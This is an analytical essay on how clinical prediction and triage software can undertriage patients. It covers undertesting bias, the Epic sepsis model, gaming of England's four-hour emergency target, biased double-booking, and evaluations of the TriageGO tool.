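Developers often count untested patients as free of the disease. The alternative is to train only on tested patients, but the resulting model might not apply to anyone else. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines the effects of counting untested patients as disease-free when clinicians test one group less than another.

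Suppose 5% of women with the same symptoms as the 61-year-old with nausea are having a heart attack, but physicians test only 40% of these women, chosen more or less at random. The records will show heart attacks in 2% of the whole group. If the threshold for level 2 is 2.5%, a model trained on these records will send all of the women to the waiting room, although their true risk is twice the threshold.

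Undertesting does not always distort the ranking of one group against another. Chang and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- If both groups have the same mix of symptoms, and the symptoms mean the same thing in both, a model that has only the symptoms cannot tell the groups apart. Missed cases lower the scores of similar patients in both groups equally.
- If the symptoms mean the same thing but one group is at higher risk, the result depends on which group goes untested. In simulations, the model ranked the two groups less and less equally as physicians missed more cases in the high-risk group. When they missed cases in the low-risk group instead, the AUCs of the two groups differed by at most 0.01, because the fully tested group still supplied most of the examples of disease.
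- If the disease looks different in the two groups, the ranking can go wrong when physicians order tests according to the signs that are typical of only one of them.

Heart attacks may be an example of the third situation. If physicians mainly test patients with chest pain, they will find most heart attacks that cause chest pain but a smaller share of those that cause only nausea and fatigue. A model trained on the results will then lower its risk estimate when a patient has nausea.

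These results come from simulated patients and idealised testing rules. To see whether testing rates differ in practice, Chang and colleagues compared about 338,000 admissions of White patients and 80,000 of Black patients at a Boston hospital whose records researchers often use to train models. Black patients were less likely to have several common tests, including blood counts, chest X-rays and blood cultures. They might have needed fewer tests, so the difference does not prove undertesting, but it is a good reason not to treat a missing test in those records as a sign of health.

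### Following the clinician's suspicion

Blood cultures are important in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software to warn of sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model, which is separate from Epic's deterioration index, recalculates each inpatient's score every 20 minutes. Its inputs include whether the patient has received antibiotics, which clinicians often give because they already suspect an infection.

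Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model could identify patients with sepsis before clinicians did. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They took the highest score from each stay, first using every score up to discharge, then only those from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and finally only those from before a clinician first showed suspicion of sepsis by ordering antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

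| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance, so a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the hospital. The middle row shows the usual test of such a model. The result looks better there because in 85% of sepsis cases clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria, so the model could score well by detecting their orders. By then, clinicians already suspect sepsis, and an alert may draw their attention away from a patient nobody has noticed.

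Some of the drop probably occurs because less information is available early in a stay. To estimate how much, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about current orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they evaluated it only up to the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. This drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that more than half of Epic's drop might have happened without any reliance on orders. The rest is consistent with the researchers' view, reported in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), that the model's data partly encode clinicians' suspicion.

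The study covers one medical centre and the version of the model then in use there. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and had published benefits to patients. Patients could benefit even if the model never flags sepsis before clinicians suspect it, since an alert could prompt a clinician who has already ordered a blood culture to start treatment sooner. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, which are the hospitals that most need help sorting patients.

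Removing antibiotics and test orders from the inputs would not fully solve the problem, because the label can also depend on testing. Many definitions of sepsis require test results, so an untested patient cannot meet them. The label can also come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases and chose when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a common definition that developers use as a label. A model that perfectly predicted Sepsis-3 6 hours ahead would still alert these clinicians, on average, an hour after they wanted to start treatment.

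### Two kinds of error

In each of these cases, the distance between what a patient needs and what the model predicts has two parts:

need − prediction = (need − proxy) + (proxy − prediction)

The usual tests of a model, such as its AUC or its calibration against the recorded label, measure only its error in predicting that label. Better algorithms and more records of the same kind also reduce only this error. In the care-management study, it was close to zero on average for both Black and White patients, and the whole racial gap came from the difference between the label and illness.

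Measuring the first part requires separate evidence of need, such as the blood test in the diabetes survey or the later records in the stroke study. Modenesi and colleagues note that their audit could detect the fault in the cost-based score only because the data included a better measure of health.

That evidence can come from a subset of patients. The diabetes survey tested a sample of the population, and a hospital could test a random sample of its own patients, including those whom clinicians would not normally test. When several labels are already on record, choosing between them may take even less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a label-comparison method to the care-management problem, and 1,024 records, about 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased label.

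## What happens when the objective is throughput?

Some health care software aims to raise throughput, the number of patients a service handles per unit of time. Hospitals usually track it through waiting times or length of stay. Throughput doesn't measure who needs care most, but raising it can still help patients in need, because those treated sooner have less time to deteriorate in the waiting room.

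### Delay and death

St Emlyn's *JC*, a journal-club review on an emergency medicine blog, discusses a study of 5.2 million patients admitted through English emergency departments between 2016 and 2018. The 30-day death rate began to rise after five hours in the department and kept rising up to twelve hours. The researchers estimated one extra death for every 191 patients who waited 4 to 6 hours for admission, one for every 82 who waited 6 to 8 hours, and one for every 72 who waited 8 to 12 hours. They adjusted for age, other illnesses, deprivation and crowding, but did not know how ill each patient was on arrival. Patients with complicated problems take longer to assess and are more likely to die anyway, so delay may not have caused all of these deaths.

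The Office for National Statistics' *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025) covers 6.7 million people, including those who went home, but excludes the 1.5% who needed immediate care. Compared with patients who spent two hours in the department, the odds of dying within 30 days of leaving were 1.6 times as high for those who spent six hours and 2.1 times as high for those who spent twelve. Among patients who were not admitted, the odds were 2.8 times as high for those who spent twelve hours as for those who spent two. The statisticians adjusted for the main complaint and for the health people had reported in the census. They had no data on crowding and describe the result only as an association.

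Severity can also bias such comparisons in the opposite direction, making faster care appear harmful because the sickest patients tend to move fastest. In *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department*, patients who reached intensive care within four hours died more often than those who took longer, but the difference disappeared after adjustment.

One way to reduce this problem is to compare patients with the same injury. *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients* follows 6,170 people aged 60 or over. Those who took more than four hours to reach the ward had 44% higher mortality at 30 days, after adjustment for confusion, other illnesses, mobility and the time to surgery. Patients who were confused or had more illnesses, who are the least able to withstand a long wait, were also more likely to be delayed.

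### The four-hour target

A government target provides stronger evidence that delay itself causes deaths. From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95% in 2010, and hospitals have not met it nationally since July 2015, according to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a penalty of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned on average for treating one.

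Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They based their analysis on the large spike in patients leaving just before four hours. They had no control group, because the four-hour target applied to every hospital and no systematic waiting-time data existed from before it. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers leaving before three hours or after 6 hours 40 minutes, and used it to estimate when the patients in between would have left without the target.

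Gruber and colleagues did the same for admissions and deaths. Patients who leave just before four hours may have unusual outcomes because the target adds patients to that group who would otherwise have stayed longer and are generally sicker. The researchers estimated how much this change in the mix of patients affected outcomes, subtracted it, and attributed the remaining difference to the target.

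The target shortened affected patients' stays by an average of 21 minutes, and by 59 minutes for those whose stays it cut from over four hours to under four. The 30-day mortality rate among affected patients fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, but the reduction had shrunk to 3% by one year. The policy cost about $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming the benefit lasted a year.

Shorter stays seem to explain the lower mortality better than extra admissions do. Patients with more severe diagnoses had larger reductions in both length of stay and deaths, but no larger increase in admissions. When the wards were fuller, the target led to fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about as much.

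The method assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through were typical of everyone who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. They were similar in age and in how often they came by ambulance, but had slightly more previous illness, which would, if anything, make the estimated benefit too small. The effect is still surprisingly large. If all of the benefit went to the patients who left about an hour earlier, that hour reduced their risk of death by roughly one percentage point. The study of English admissions associates a similar difference with a wait of 6 to 8 hours. The direction of this result is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

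### Gaming around the deadline

Staff also met the four-hour target in ways that did little for patients. Gruber and colleagues found that the target raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12%, with no detectable increase in inpatient procedures or length of stay. They conclude that many of the extra admissions were placeholders that moved patients out of the department before the deadline. Inpatient costs rose by about 5%. A model trained to predict admission from these records would partly learn which patients were often near the four-hour mark.

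Falsified times seem to have been a smaller problem. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* explains how to detect them under a six-hour target. About 10% of patients with recorded stays of 360 to 369 minutes should have a stay of exactly 360. A much higher share suggests that staff are rounding times down to meet the target. Gruber and colleagues ran a similar test on the English records and estimated that fewer than 1% had false times. Nearly a quarter of hospitals also missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12, which would be odd if staff could easily change the records.

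The deadline also affected who got clinicians' attention. When more patients were close to four hours, new arrivals who were likely to need a long stay waited longer, but those with shorter expected stays did not. Clinicians apparently shifted their attention from new patients to similar ones who were about to breach the target. But delay may do much more harm to a patient who has just arrived with a worsening infection than to one who has been stable for 3 hours 50 minutes.

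A deadline also gives staff no reason to hurry once they have missed it. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* describes a common view that, under England's eight-minute ambulance target, reaching a patient in 8.01 minutes and saving their life counted as a failure. Some services allegedly stationed ambulances in densely populated areas, where they could meet the target more often, at the expense of rural patients.

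Despite these distortions, the four-hour target probably saved lives, perhaps partly because it limited the longest stays. Patients who were later admitted spent an average of 223 minutes in the department, compared with 155 for all patients, so the pressure fell mainly on the care of people who were sicker than average. An objective based on average waiting time would create a different incentive.

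### What an average rewards

The quickest way to reduce the average wait is to first treat the patients who need the least time. Suppose Patient A still needs an hour of the clinician's time and Patient C still needs five minutes, but Patient B now needs 90 minutes instead of 20. B's risk of death rises fastest, by 2 percentage points an hour.

| Order | Average wait | Total added risk of death |
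|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 23 minutes | 2.2 points |
| C, B, A | 33 minutes | 1.0 points |

Software that minimised the average wait would use the first order and leave B until last. The cμ rule, which also accounts for the harm of delay, would give the second. A manager who saw only the waiting times would think the first queue was better run, although it adds more than twice as much risk.

The average wait can also fall when patients give up and leave. Suppose nine patients wait 30 minutes each and a tenth would have waited four hours, for an average of 51 minutes. If the tenth patient leaves after three hours and the hospital counts only patients whom a clinician saw, the average falls to 30 minutes, though nobody was seen sooner. Software trained to lower this average could learn to favour queues that make some patients leave.

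One advantage of averages over deadlines is that they still count every extra minute after four hours. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* notes that a 2019 review of the English targets proposed mean waiting time as one of four new standards. A hospital that adopts this standard would need to report the mean separately for each level of urgency, or faster treatment of minor cases could hide longer waits for serious ones.

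### Double-booking the patients who may not come

Outpatient clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so many book two patients into some slots. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) studies the effects of using machine learning to choose which patients share a slot.

The software first predicts each patient's chance of missing the appointment. It then looks for the schedule with the lowest weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the clinician's overtime and the clinician's idle time. It therefore puts the patients most likely to miss their appointments into double-booked slots or the slots just after them.

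Double-booking patients who are likely to miss their appointments causes fewer clashes than double-booking reliable ones. If two patients each have a 50% chance of not coming, both will turn up only 25% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, both will turn up 81% of the time, and one will have to wait. But a patient from the first pair who does come has a 50% chance of finding the other there too, a risk that patients with their own slots don't face. Patients who always keep their appointments can therefore wait longer because the software groups them with people who often don't.

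Samorani and colleagues used data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher predicted risk of missing appointments. Standard scheduling methods made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. The publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), presents the 30% as a finding about doctors' offices and other health facilities in general, but it comes from this one clinic's data.

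The researchers then changed the objective. In simplified form, the two versions are:

Standard: minimise (waiting time of all patients) + a × overtime + b × idle time

Altered: minimise (waiting time of the racial group that waits longest) + a × overtime + b × idle time

Here a and b are the weights on the clinician's time. Under the altered objective, the software can no longer improve a schedule's score by shifting waiting from one group to another. In this clinic, the altered objective eliminated the racial gap, and its schedules were about as efficient as the standard method's. Many different schedules were probably almost equally efficient, and nothing in the standard objective favored a fair one. The researchers also tried methods that did not use race, but none was both efficient and fair.

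Neither objective depends on how ill anyone is. A patient with worsening symptoms and a history of missed appointments could end up in a double-booked slot even if the average wait was the same for every racial group.

### Case managers for the patients who were leaving anyway

Data analysts at the University of Chicago's hospital wanted to shorten inpatient stays. Marshall Chin, a physician and professor there, describes the project in UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*. The analysts planned to predict which patients could go home early and assign them case managers, who would remove any remaining obstacles to discharge.

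The analysts began with clinical data, then found that adding the patient's ZIP code made the predictions more accurate. But patients from poor or predominantly African American neighbourhoods tended to stay in hospital longer. The model would therefore have sent case managers mainly to richer, whiter patients and away from people more likely to need help. Chin says the analysts were horrified when they saw this. They then worked with the hospital's diversity and equity committee on formal checks for later algorithms. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018), which Chin co-wrote, presents the same case as a hypothetical.

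The plan may have been poor even as a way to free beds. Suppose one patient will probably leave tomorrow, and a case manager could get them out two hours sooner. Another will be well enough to leave in three days but will then wait two more days for home care unless a case manager arranges it in advance. A model that predicts early discharge ranks the first patient higher, although helping the second would free far more bed time. The hospital needed to predict how many days a case manager would save for each patient, which is a form of capacity to benefit, and a more accurate forecast of who would leave first would not have provided that.

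Rajkomar and colleagues suggest equal allocation, which means adjusting the model's thresholds so that each group gets a proportionate share of the case managers. This would have protected patients from poorer neighbourhoods as a group, but within each group the case managers would still have gone to patients who were about to leave anyway.

Not every discharge model shows such a pattern. Medical Xpress reports on one from researchers at the University of Maryland and Johns Hopkins, who found no sign that hospitals were pushing poorer or non-white patients out too early. Discharging patients too early is a different harm from the one in Chicago, where the concern was who would get help. The same report mentions an earlier study in which crowded hospitals discharged some surgical patients too soon and had to readmit them. A hospital that rewards short stays should therefore count readmissions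 too.

### What buyers of triage software count

The triage tool that Levin and colleagues describe, TriageGO, is a Danaher product. Their 2026 paper is an economic evaluation of the tool and shows which benefits the manufacturer expects hospitals to pay for. Four of the eight authors, including Levin, list an affiliation with Danaher or with Radiometer, which Danaher owns.

The evaluation compares the 180 days before and after each of three emergency departments introduced the tool. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, visits rose by 9.6%, and hospital revenue rose by $15.4 million. The operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most of the department's costs are fixed, as hospital managers usually assume, but by only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same, as policy analysts often assume.

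The same assumptions determine what the tool is worth. If it raises throughput by 5% at a department with more demand than it can meet, the hospital would break even paying $66.02 per visit under the first method, but only $4.69 under the second. If the faster flow brought in no extra patients, the hospital could save only on overtime and contract staff, and the break-even price under the first method would be $8.00. The tool is worth most to a hospital that uses the saved time for more paying visits.

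Some of the growth in visits may have had other causes. The first department introduced the tool in May 2021, so its comparison period fell during the pandemic, when many people avoided emergency departments. Levin and colleagues adjusted the change in length of stay for other factors, which lowered the estimate from 19 minutes to about 16. However, their revenue figures include all of the growth in visits.

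The tool also raised the share of patients at levels 4 and 5, who can often use the fast track, from 23.9% to 35.4%, and lowered the share at level 3 from 48.8% to 39.7%. This is good for patients if those who moved down had minor problems. But the economic model has no term for undertriage, deaths or pain, so it treats correct and dangerous downgrades the same way. If the 61-year-old woman with nausea went to the fast track and left an hour later with antacids, her short stay would count as an efficiency gain, and a second visit the next day with a heart attack would add revenue.

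Levin and colleagues reported patient outcomes in a separate clinical evaluation, and a financial study does not have to repeat them. But a hospital that chose or adjusted the software using only the financial model would be optimising for throughput.

The evaluation also leaves out the 2.2% of patients who left before staff had decided whether to admit or discharge them. The omission probably doesn't explain the improvement here, because the published totals imply that this share barely changed, from 2.3% before the tool was introduced to 2.2% afterwards.

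*Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (2026) applies a similar approach to a hospital sepsis alert. It calculates the annual benefit by multiplying the savings per patient by the number of patients with sepsis, the adoption rate and the system's accuracy. It sets accuracy at 0.85, a figure it supports partly with published AUCs. AUC is a poor choice here because even random scores, which have an AUC of 0.5, would be credited with half of the possible savings.

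### Objective, constraint or side effect

Throughput is a reasonable objective when the decision doesn't put one patient ahead of another. A hospital can use it to decide how many nurses to schedule, how to speed up laboratory results or when to prepare ward beds. These changes may also shorten long stays more than triage software can, because many patients wait hours in the emergency department for a bed after their assessment.

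When software ranks patients, it should weight each patient's waiting time by the harm the wait causes. Kellogg Insight's *AI takes on triage* (2026) describes how the operations researchers Itai Gurvich and Jan Van Mieghem tested this idea by comparing two models that ranked patients by their chest X-rays. One model diagnosed each patient first and then assigned a priority, while the other set the priority directly, aiming to minimise the harm of making the wrong patient wait. The direct model reduced total harm-weighted waiting time and shortened the waits of the most urgent patients. It still depends on someone deciding how heavily to weight each patient's wait.

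A maximum wait works better as a constraint on the queue than as its objective. Experience with the four-hour target suggests that a limit can save lives, but also that staff will work around it. Separate limits for each urgency level would make it harder to meet the target by treating minor cases first. Reporting how long patients wait beyond the limit would give staff a reason not to neglect those who have already passed it.

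For a triage tool meant to find the patients who most need attention, the hospital should treat length of stay and the number of visits as side effects. It should break them down by urgency and patient group, include everyone who left without being seen, and publish them alongside the tool's undertriage rate.

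## Whom do models trained on patient outcomes undertriage?

TriageGO moved many patients to less urgent levels, and whether that was safe depends on who those patients were. On average, models trained on patient outcomes seem to identify critically ill patients at least as well as nurses do, but few studies report which patients the models miss.

### How three risks become one level

TriageGO grew out of e-triage, a system that researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed. *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* (Levin, Toerper and colleagues, 2018) tested e-triage on 172,726 visits to urban and community emergency departments. Four of the paper's ten authors listed an affiliation with the company StoCastic.

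Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, describe a later version. Its inputs are the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, way of arriving and active medical problems, but not race. Three separate random forests use these inputs. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each built from a random sample of the records, and its prediction combines those of all the trees. Each forest predicts one outcome:

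| Outcome | What counts | Levels it mainly decides |
|---|---|---|
| Critical care | Death in hospital or direct admission to intensive care | 1 and 2 |
| Emergency procedure | Surgery or cardiac catheterisation within 12 hours of leaving the department | 1 and 2 |
| Admission | A stay in any inpatient unit, including at another hospital | 3, 4 and 5 |

In this version, a predicted risk of 15% or more for either of the first two outcomes puts a patient in level 1. The developers adjust the cut-offs to each hospital's mix of levels, so the same predicted risk could mean level 2 in one department and level 3 in another.

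The tool compares each risk with its own cut-off, so it can give too low a priority to patients with moderate risks of both serious outcomes. Suppose the cut-off for level 2 is 2.5% for each. A patient with a 2.4% risk of critical care and a 2.4% risk of an emergency procedure goes to level 3, although the chance of at least one could be as high as 4.8%. A patient with a 2.6% risk of critical care and almost no chance of a procedure goes to level 2.

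Some emergencies lead to none of the three outcomes. A patient who needs adrenaline at once for a severe allergic reaction is level 1 on the ESI, but if they go home the same day, the training data show no critical care, procedure or admission. Someone in a sickle cell crisis who goes home after strong painkillers also has none of these outcomes recorded. A model trained on these labels will tend to underestimate how urgent such patients are, and the nurse has to overrule it.

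Small changes in a definition can also matter. In their 2026 economic evaluation, Levin and colleagues define the emergency outcome as surgery in a dedicated operating room suite. Read literally, that excludes most cardiac catheterisations, which hospitals usually perform in a separate laboratory. If the 61-year-old with nausea had a blocked artery reopened there and recovered on an ordinary ward, she would count only as an admission, an outcome that mainly affects the choice among levels 3 to 5. The wording may just be shorthand, but a hospital buying the tool should ask whether the emergency outcome includes catheterisation.

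### Moving patients up from level 3

In the 2018 test, e-triage had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.92, depending on the outcome and the hospital, and it identified patients with these outcomes at least as well as the ESI did. In the comparison, both systems placed the same share of patients at each level, so e-triage couldn't do better just by giving more people a high priority.

Nurses had placed more than 65% of visits at level 3. E-triage would have moved up 14,326 of these patients, over a tenth of the group. Of those, 6.2% needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% at level 3, and 45.4% were admitted, compared with 18.9%. About 890 seriously ill patients would have gained priority, along with roughly 13,400 others. The change is worthwhile if missing one seriously ill patient is at least 15 times as bad as moving up a patient who didn't need it.

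But because the levels stayed the same size, other patients had to lose priority. The overall results suggest that these patients were generally at lower risk, but a group of them could still have been put in danger. A study of undertriage by this system should first describe the patients who lost priority.

The researchers also checked the system against blood tests for troponin, which rises when the heart is damaged, and lactate, which can rise when tissues lack oxygen. These results depend less than the main outcomes do on a physician's decision to admit, but they exist only for patients clinicians chose to test.

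### TriageGO at Yale New Haven

Taylor, Chmura and colleagues published the clinical evaluation of TriageGO in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. It covers the same before-and-after periods as the economic evaluation by Levin and colleagues, at three emergency departments of Yale New Haven Health. The published counts show how the levels changed:

| Level | Visits before | Visits after |
|---|---|---|
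| 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Nurses assigned almost exactly the same number of patients to the top two triage levels, even though there were 7,840 more visits. If nurses with the tool also found a larger share of critically ill patients, they must have become better at identifying them, because they did not upgrade more people.

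The developers of the AI triage tool used at Yale New Haven Health say it detects severe illness more accurately. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health* (2025), which announces a webinar on the research, promises evidence of this improvement, "especially for marginalized groups". It also reports that time to initial care fell by 33% and that critically ill patients got care 17.3% sooner.

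The main publication on race is a short article by Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*. According to AI CERTs' *Racial Disparity Report spotlights AI triage inequities*, sensitivity for severe illness rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 points for White patients. AI CERTs sells professional certifications and is a weak source for a clinical result, so these numbers need checking against the original article. If they are right, sensitivity rose 5.3 points more for Black patients than for White patients, but whether that closed the gap depends on its original size.

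The webinar announcement also describes a "safe reclassification" of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients. That number is the relative fall in level 3's share of visits. It doesn't measure safety, which depends on how many of the patients who moved down later deteriorated, came back or died. The developers report elsewhere that Johns Hopkins began using the tool in place of the ESI in 2017 and moved patients from level 3 to levels 4 and 5 without increasing their risk (Hinson, 2023).

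In a before-and-after study, other changes can look like effects of the tool. The three departments started using it at different times, so a single outside event is less likely to explain all the results. Still, the extra visits may have been for milder cases, which would lower the share of patients at the top levels with or without the software. Comparing these departments with similar ones that had not yet introduced the tool would help settle this.

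The developers have also done much of the testing. Johns Hopkins, Levin and Hinson are entitled to royalties from the technology. The equity article has seven authors, three of whom list an affiliation with Beckman Coulter, which Danaher owns. An independent evaluation would now be more useful than another by the same team, although these ties don't make the existing results wrong.

### The wider evidence

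Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 comparative studies of triage with AI, machine learning or telehealth, published between 2010 and 2025. Only four, all of adults, were similar enough to pool their results for predicting critical care or deterioration. Their combined AUC was 0.874. The models differed widely, and Ashour and El-Banna estimate that the AUC in a new setting would probably lie between 0.80 and 0.92. In four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI models' AUCs were 0.065 to 0.120 higher than the alternative's.

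A model can have a higher AUC than another and still miss more critically ill patients at the cut-off between triage levels 2 and 3, which decides who is taken in immediately and who waits. Ashour and El-Banna found that many studies did not fully report results at such thresholds, and that calibration and testing at new hospitals were also weak.

The review projects that AI triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. At worst, that is 120 false alarms for 12 patients found, or 10 per patient, while a hospital with a 2.5% threshold already accepts 39. But these figures are scenarios based on assumed thresholds and rates of illness. The review's equity findings are also projections, so they can't show that any group of patients was better or worse off.

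Randomised trials could provide much stronger evidence. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) divided 18,000 adults equally between the ESI, the Manchester scale and Infermedica's AI-supported system. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with the AI system than with the Manchester scale, and complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%.

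These effects are too large to take at face value. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.32 to 0.47. An interval that narrow would normally require around 500 deaths among the 12,000 patients in the two groups, or about 4%. In the US survey that Raita and colleagues used, only about 2% of visits ended in intensive care or death. Either the patients in this trial were extraordinarily ill or the numbers are wrong.

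### Missing medical histories

Outcome-trained models often use the problem list, the part of a patient's record where clinicians enter current and past conditions. If a condition is missing from the list, the model gets the same input as if the patient didn't have it. If the 61-year-old's diabetes were missing, her predicted risk of critical care might fall from 3% to 2%. With a cut-off of 2.5%, that would move her from level 2 to the waiting room.

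Teeple and colleagues tested how much this matters, using 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital by Black and non-Hispanic White patients. They trained a copy of TriageGO and ran it twice on each test visit, first with the problem list as it stood at triage and then with the list as it stood when the patient left the hospital or died. The difference between the runs estimates how much the tool loses when it lacks the fuller history.

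The later lists raised the AUC by 0.027 to 0.058. The improvement was about the same for Black and White patients (0.057 and 0.058 for admission), although some other performance measures changed slightly more for White patients. Missing history therefore seems to be a problem for everyone, and this test showed no sign that it hurts Black patients more.

However, the test can only restore a condition that somebody entered before the patient left. About 36% of patients in both groups had an empty list at triage. By the end of the visit, the share had fallen to 20.4% for White patients and 24.1% for Black patients. Black patients may have had fewer conditions to add, or clinicians may have looked less thoroughly for their conditions. If clinicians looked less thoroughly, the "complete" lists would still omit more of Black patients' conditions, and the test would understate how much missing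 data harms them.

The improvement may also be overstated. Some conditions on the later lists began in hospital, so no triage nurse could have known about them. The researchers repeated the analysis without updating two important examples, sepsis and acute kidney injury. Admitted patients also stay longer, which gives them more time to receive diagnoses. The later list can therefore partly reveal who was admitted, which may be why the admission model improved most.

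### When a better average leaves a group worse off

A model can beat nurses overall and still do harm. In an invented example, a hospital has 200 critically ill patients, 160 with a medical history on record and 40 who are new to the hospital. Nurses working alone find the same share of each group, 70%, because they can ask new patients about their illnesses. The model does very well with patients who have a history on record but poorly with new ones.

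| | History on record | No history | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill patients | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Nurse alone gives level 1 or 2 | 112 (70%) | 28 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Model alone gives level 1 or 2 | 136 (85%) | 22 (55%) | 158 (79%) |

The model finds 18 more critically ill patients in total, but it misses 6 new patients the nurses would have found. A study that reported only the last column would recommend the model without reservation. If new patients at this hospital were more often immigrants or uninsured, the loss would fall mainly on those groups.

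Reporting the AUC for each group may not reveal the problem. If the model ranks new patients correctly among themselves but scores them all too low, their AUC will be excellent even though many of them fall below the cut-off.

Real models outside triage show this kind of mismatch. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* examines a model that predicts which of a health system's patients will have unplanned hospital stays. Its AUC was similar across racial groups, but at a single threshold its sensitivity was highest for African American patients and low for Asian American and Pacific Islander patients. Some of this difference is expected when groups differ in how often they fall ill, because a fixed threshold catches a larger share of cases in a group with more high scores, but the patients below the threshold still go without help.

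*Comparing the performance of screening surveys versus predictive models* tested how well a model predicted which emergency patients would need social services within 30 days. The model's AUC was almost the same for White patients (0.77) and Black patients (0.75), but it identified 70% of the White patients in need and only 59% of the Black patients in need. It identified 36% of the Hispanic patients in need, though the comparison included only 203 Hispanic patients.

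### The nurse as the alternative

The same study shows why a model's errors need to be compared with what would happen without it. Among patients in need, the alternative, a screening questionnaire, identified 68% of White patients, 37% of Black patients and 28% of Hispanic patients. The model was clearly unequal, but replacing it with the questionnaire would have missed more patients in every group and widened the gaps between White patients and the other two groups.

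Triage nurses, the alternative to a model, also err more often with some patients than with others. Some of the risk factors for undertriage that Sax and colleagues found, such as a recent stay in intensive care, are already in the patient's record. Software can read the record instantly, so an outcome-trained model has a good chance of reducing these errors. It is least likely to help patients whose records are empty, for whom a nurse's questions are most useful.

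The result depends on how nurses use the recommendation. In the invented example, if the hospital always used the more urgent of the two levels, it would find at least 28 of the 40 new patients but overtriage more people. If nurses always accepted the tool's level, it would find 22. The Yale evaluation measured nurses and the tool together, which is the right test for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool. To explain a change in any group's undertriage, researchers would also need to know how often nurses overruled the tool for that group and whether they were right.

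Tests of these models have left out some groups of patients. Teeple and colleagues excluded children, anyone with a psychiatric complaint and anyone with a missing vital sign, as the original TriageGO evaluation had. Ashour and El-Banna found only two studies of children, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.99. Public results by sex, age or preferred language are hard to find for any outcome-trained triage model. AI CERTs mentions a review of 57 triage studies, only seven of which reported results separately for different groups.

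Even studies that consider race may not measure undertriage. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) compares the predicted chances of admission across racial groups for two models, one trained with race as an input and one without it. That comparison measures how much the race field changes a patient's score. To learn which model undertriages more people, researchers would have to follow the patients each model ranked low and count how many turned out to be seriously ill, including those whom physicians sent home.

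## Whom do language models undertriage?

A general language model has no triage label, so its objective is whatever its training and prompt imply, and prompts differ a good deal. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used a basic prompt that asks for a level from 1 to 5 and describes only the two ends of the scale. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) used one that describes all five levels and tells the model not to use level 2 for mild pain or routine complaints. The first prompt leaves the boundary between levels 2 and 3 to the model.

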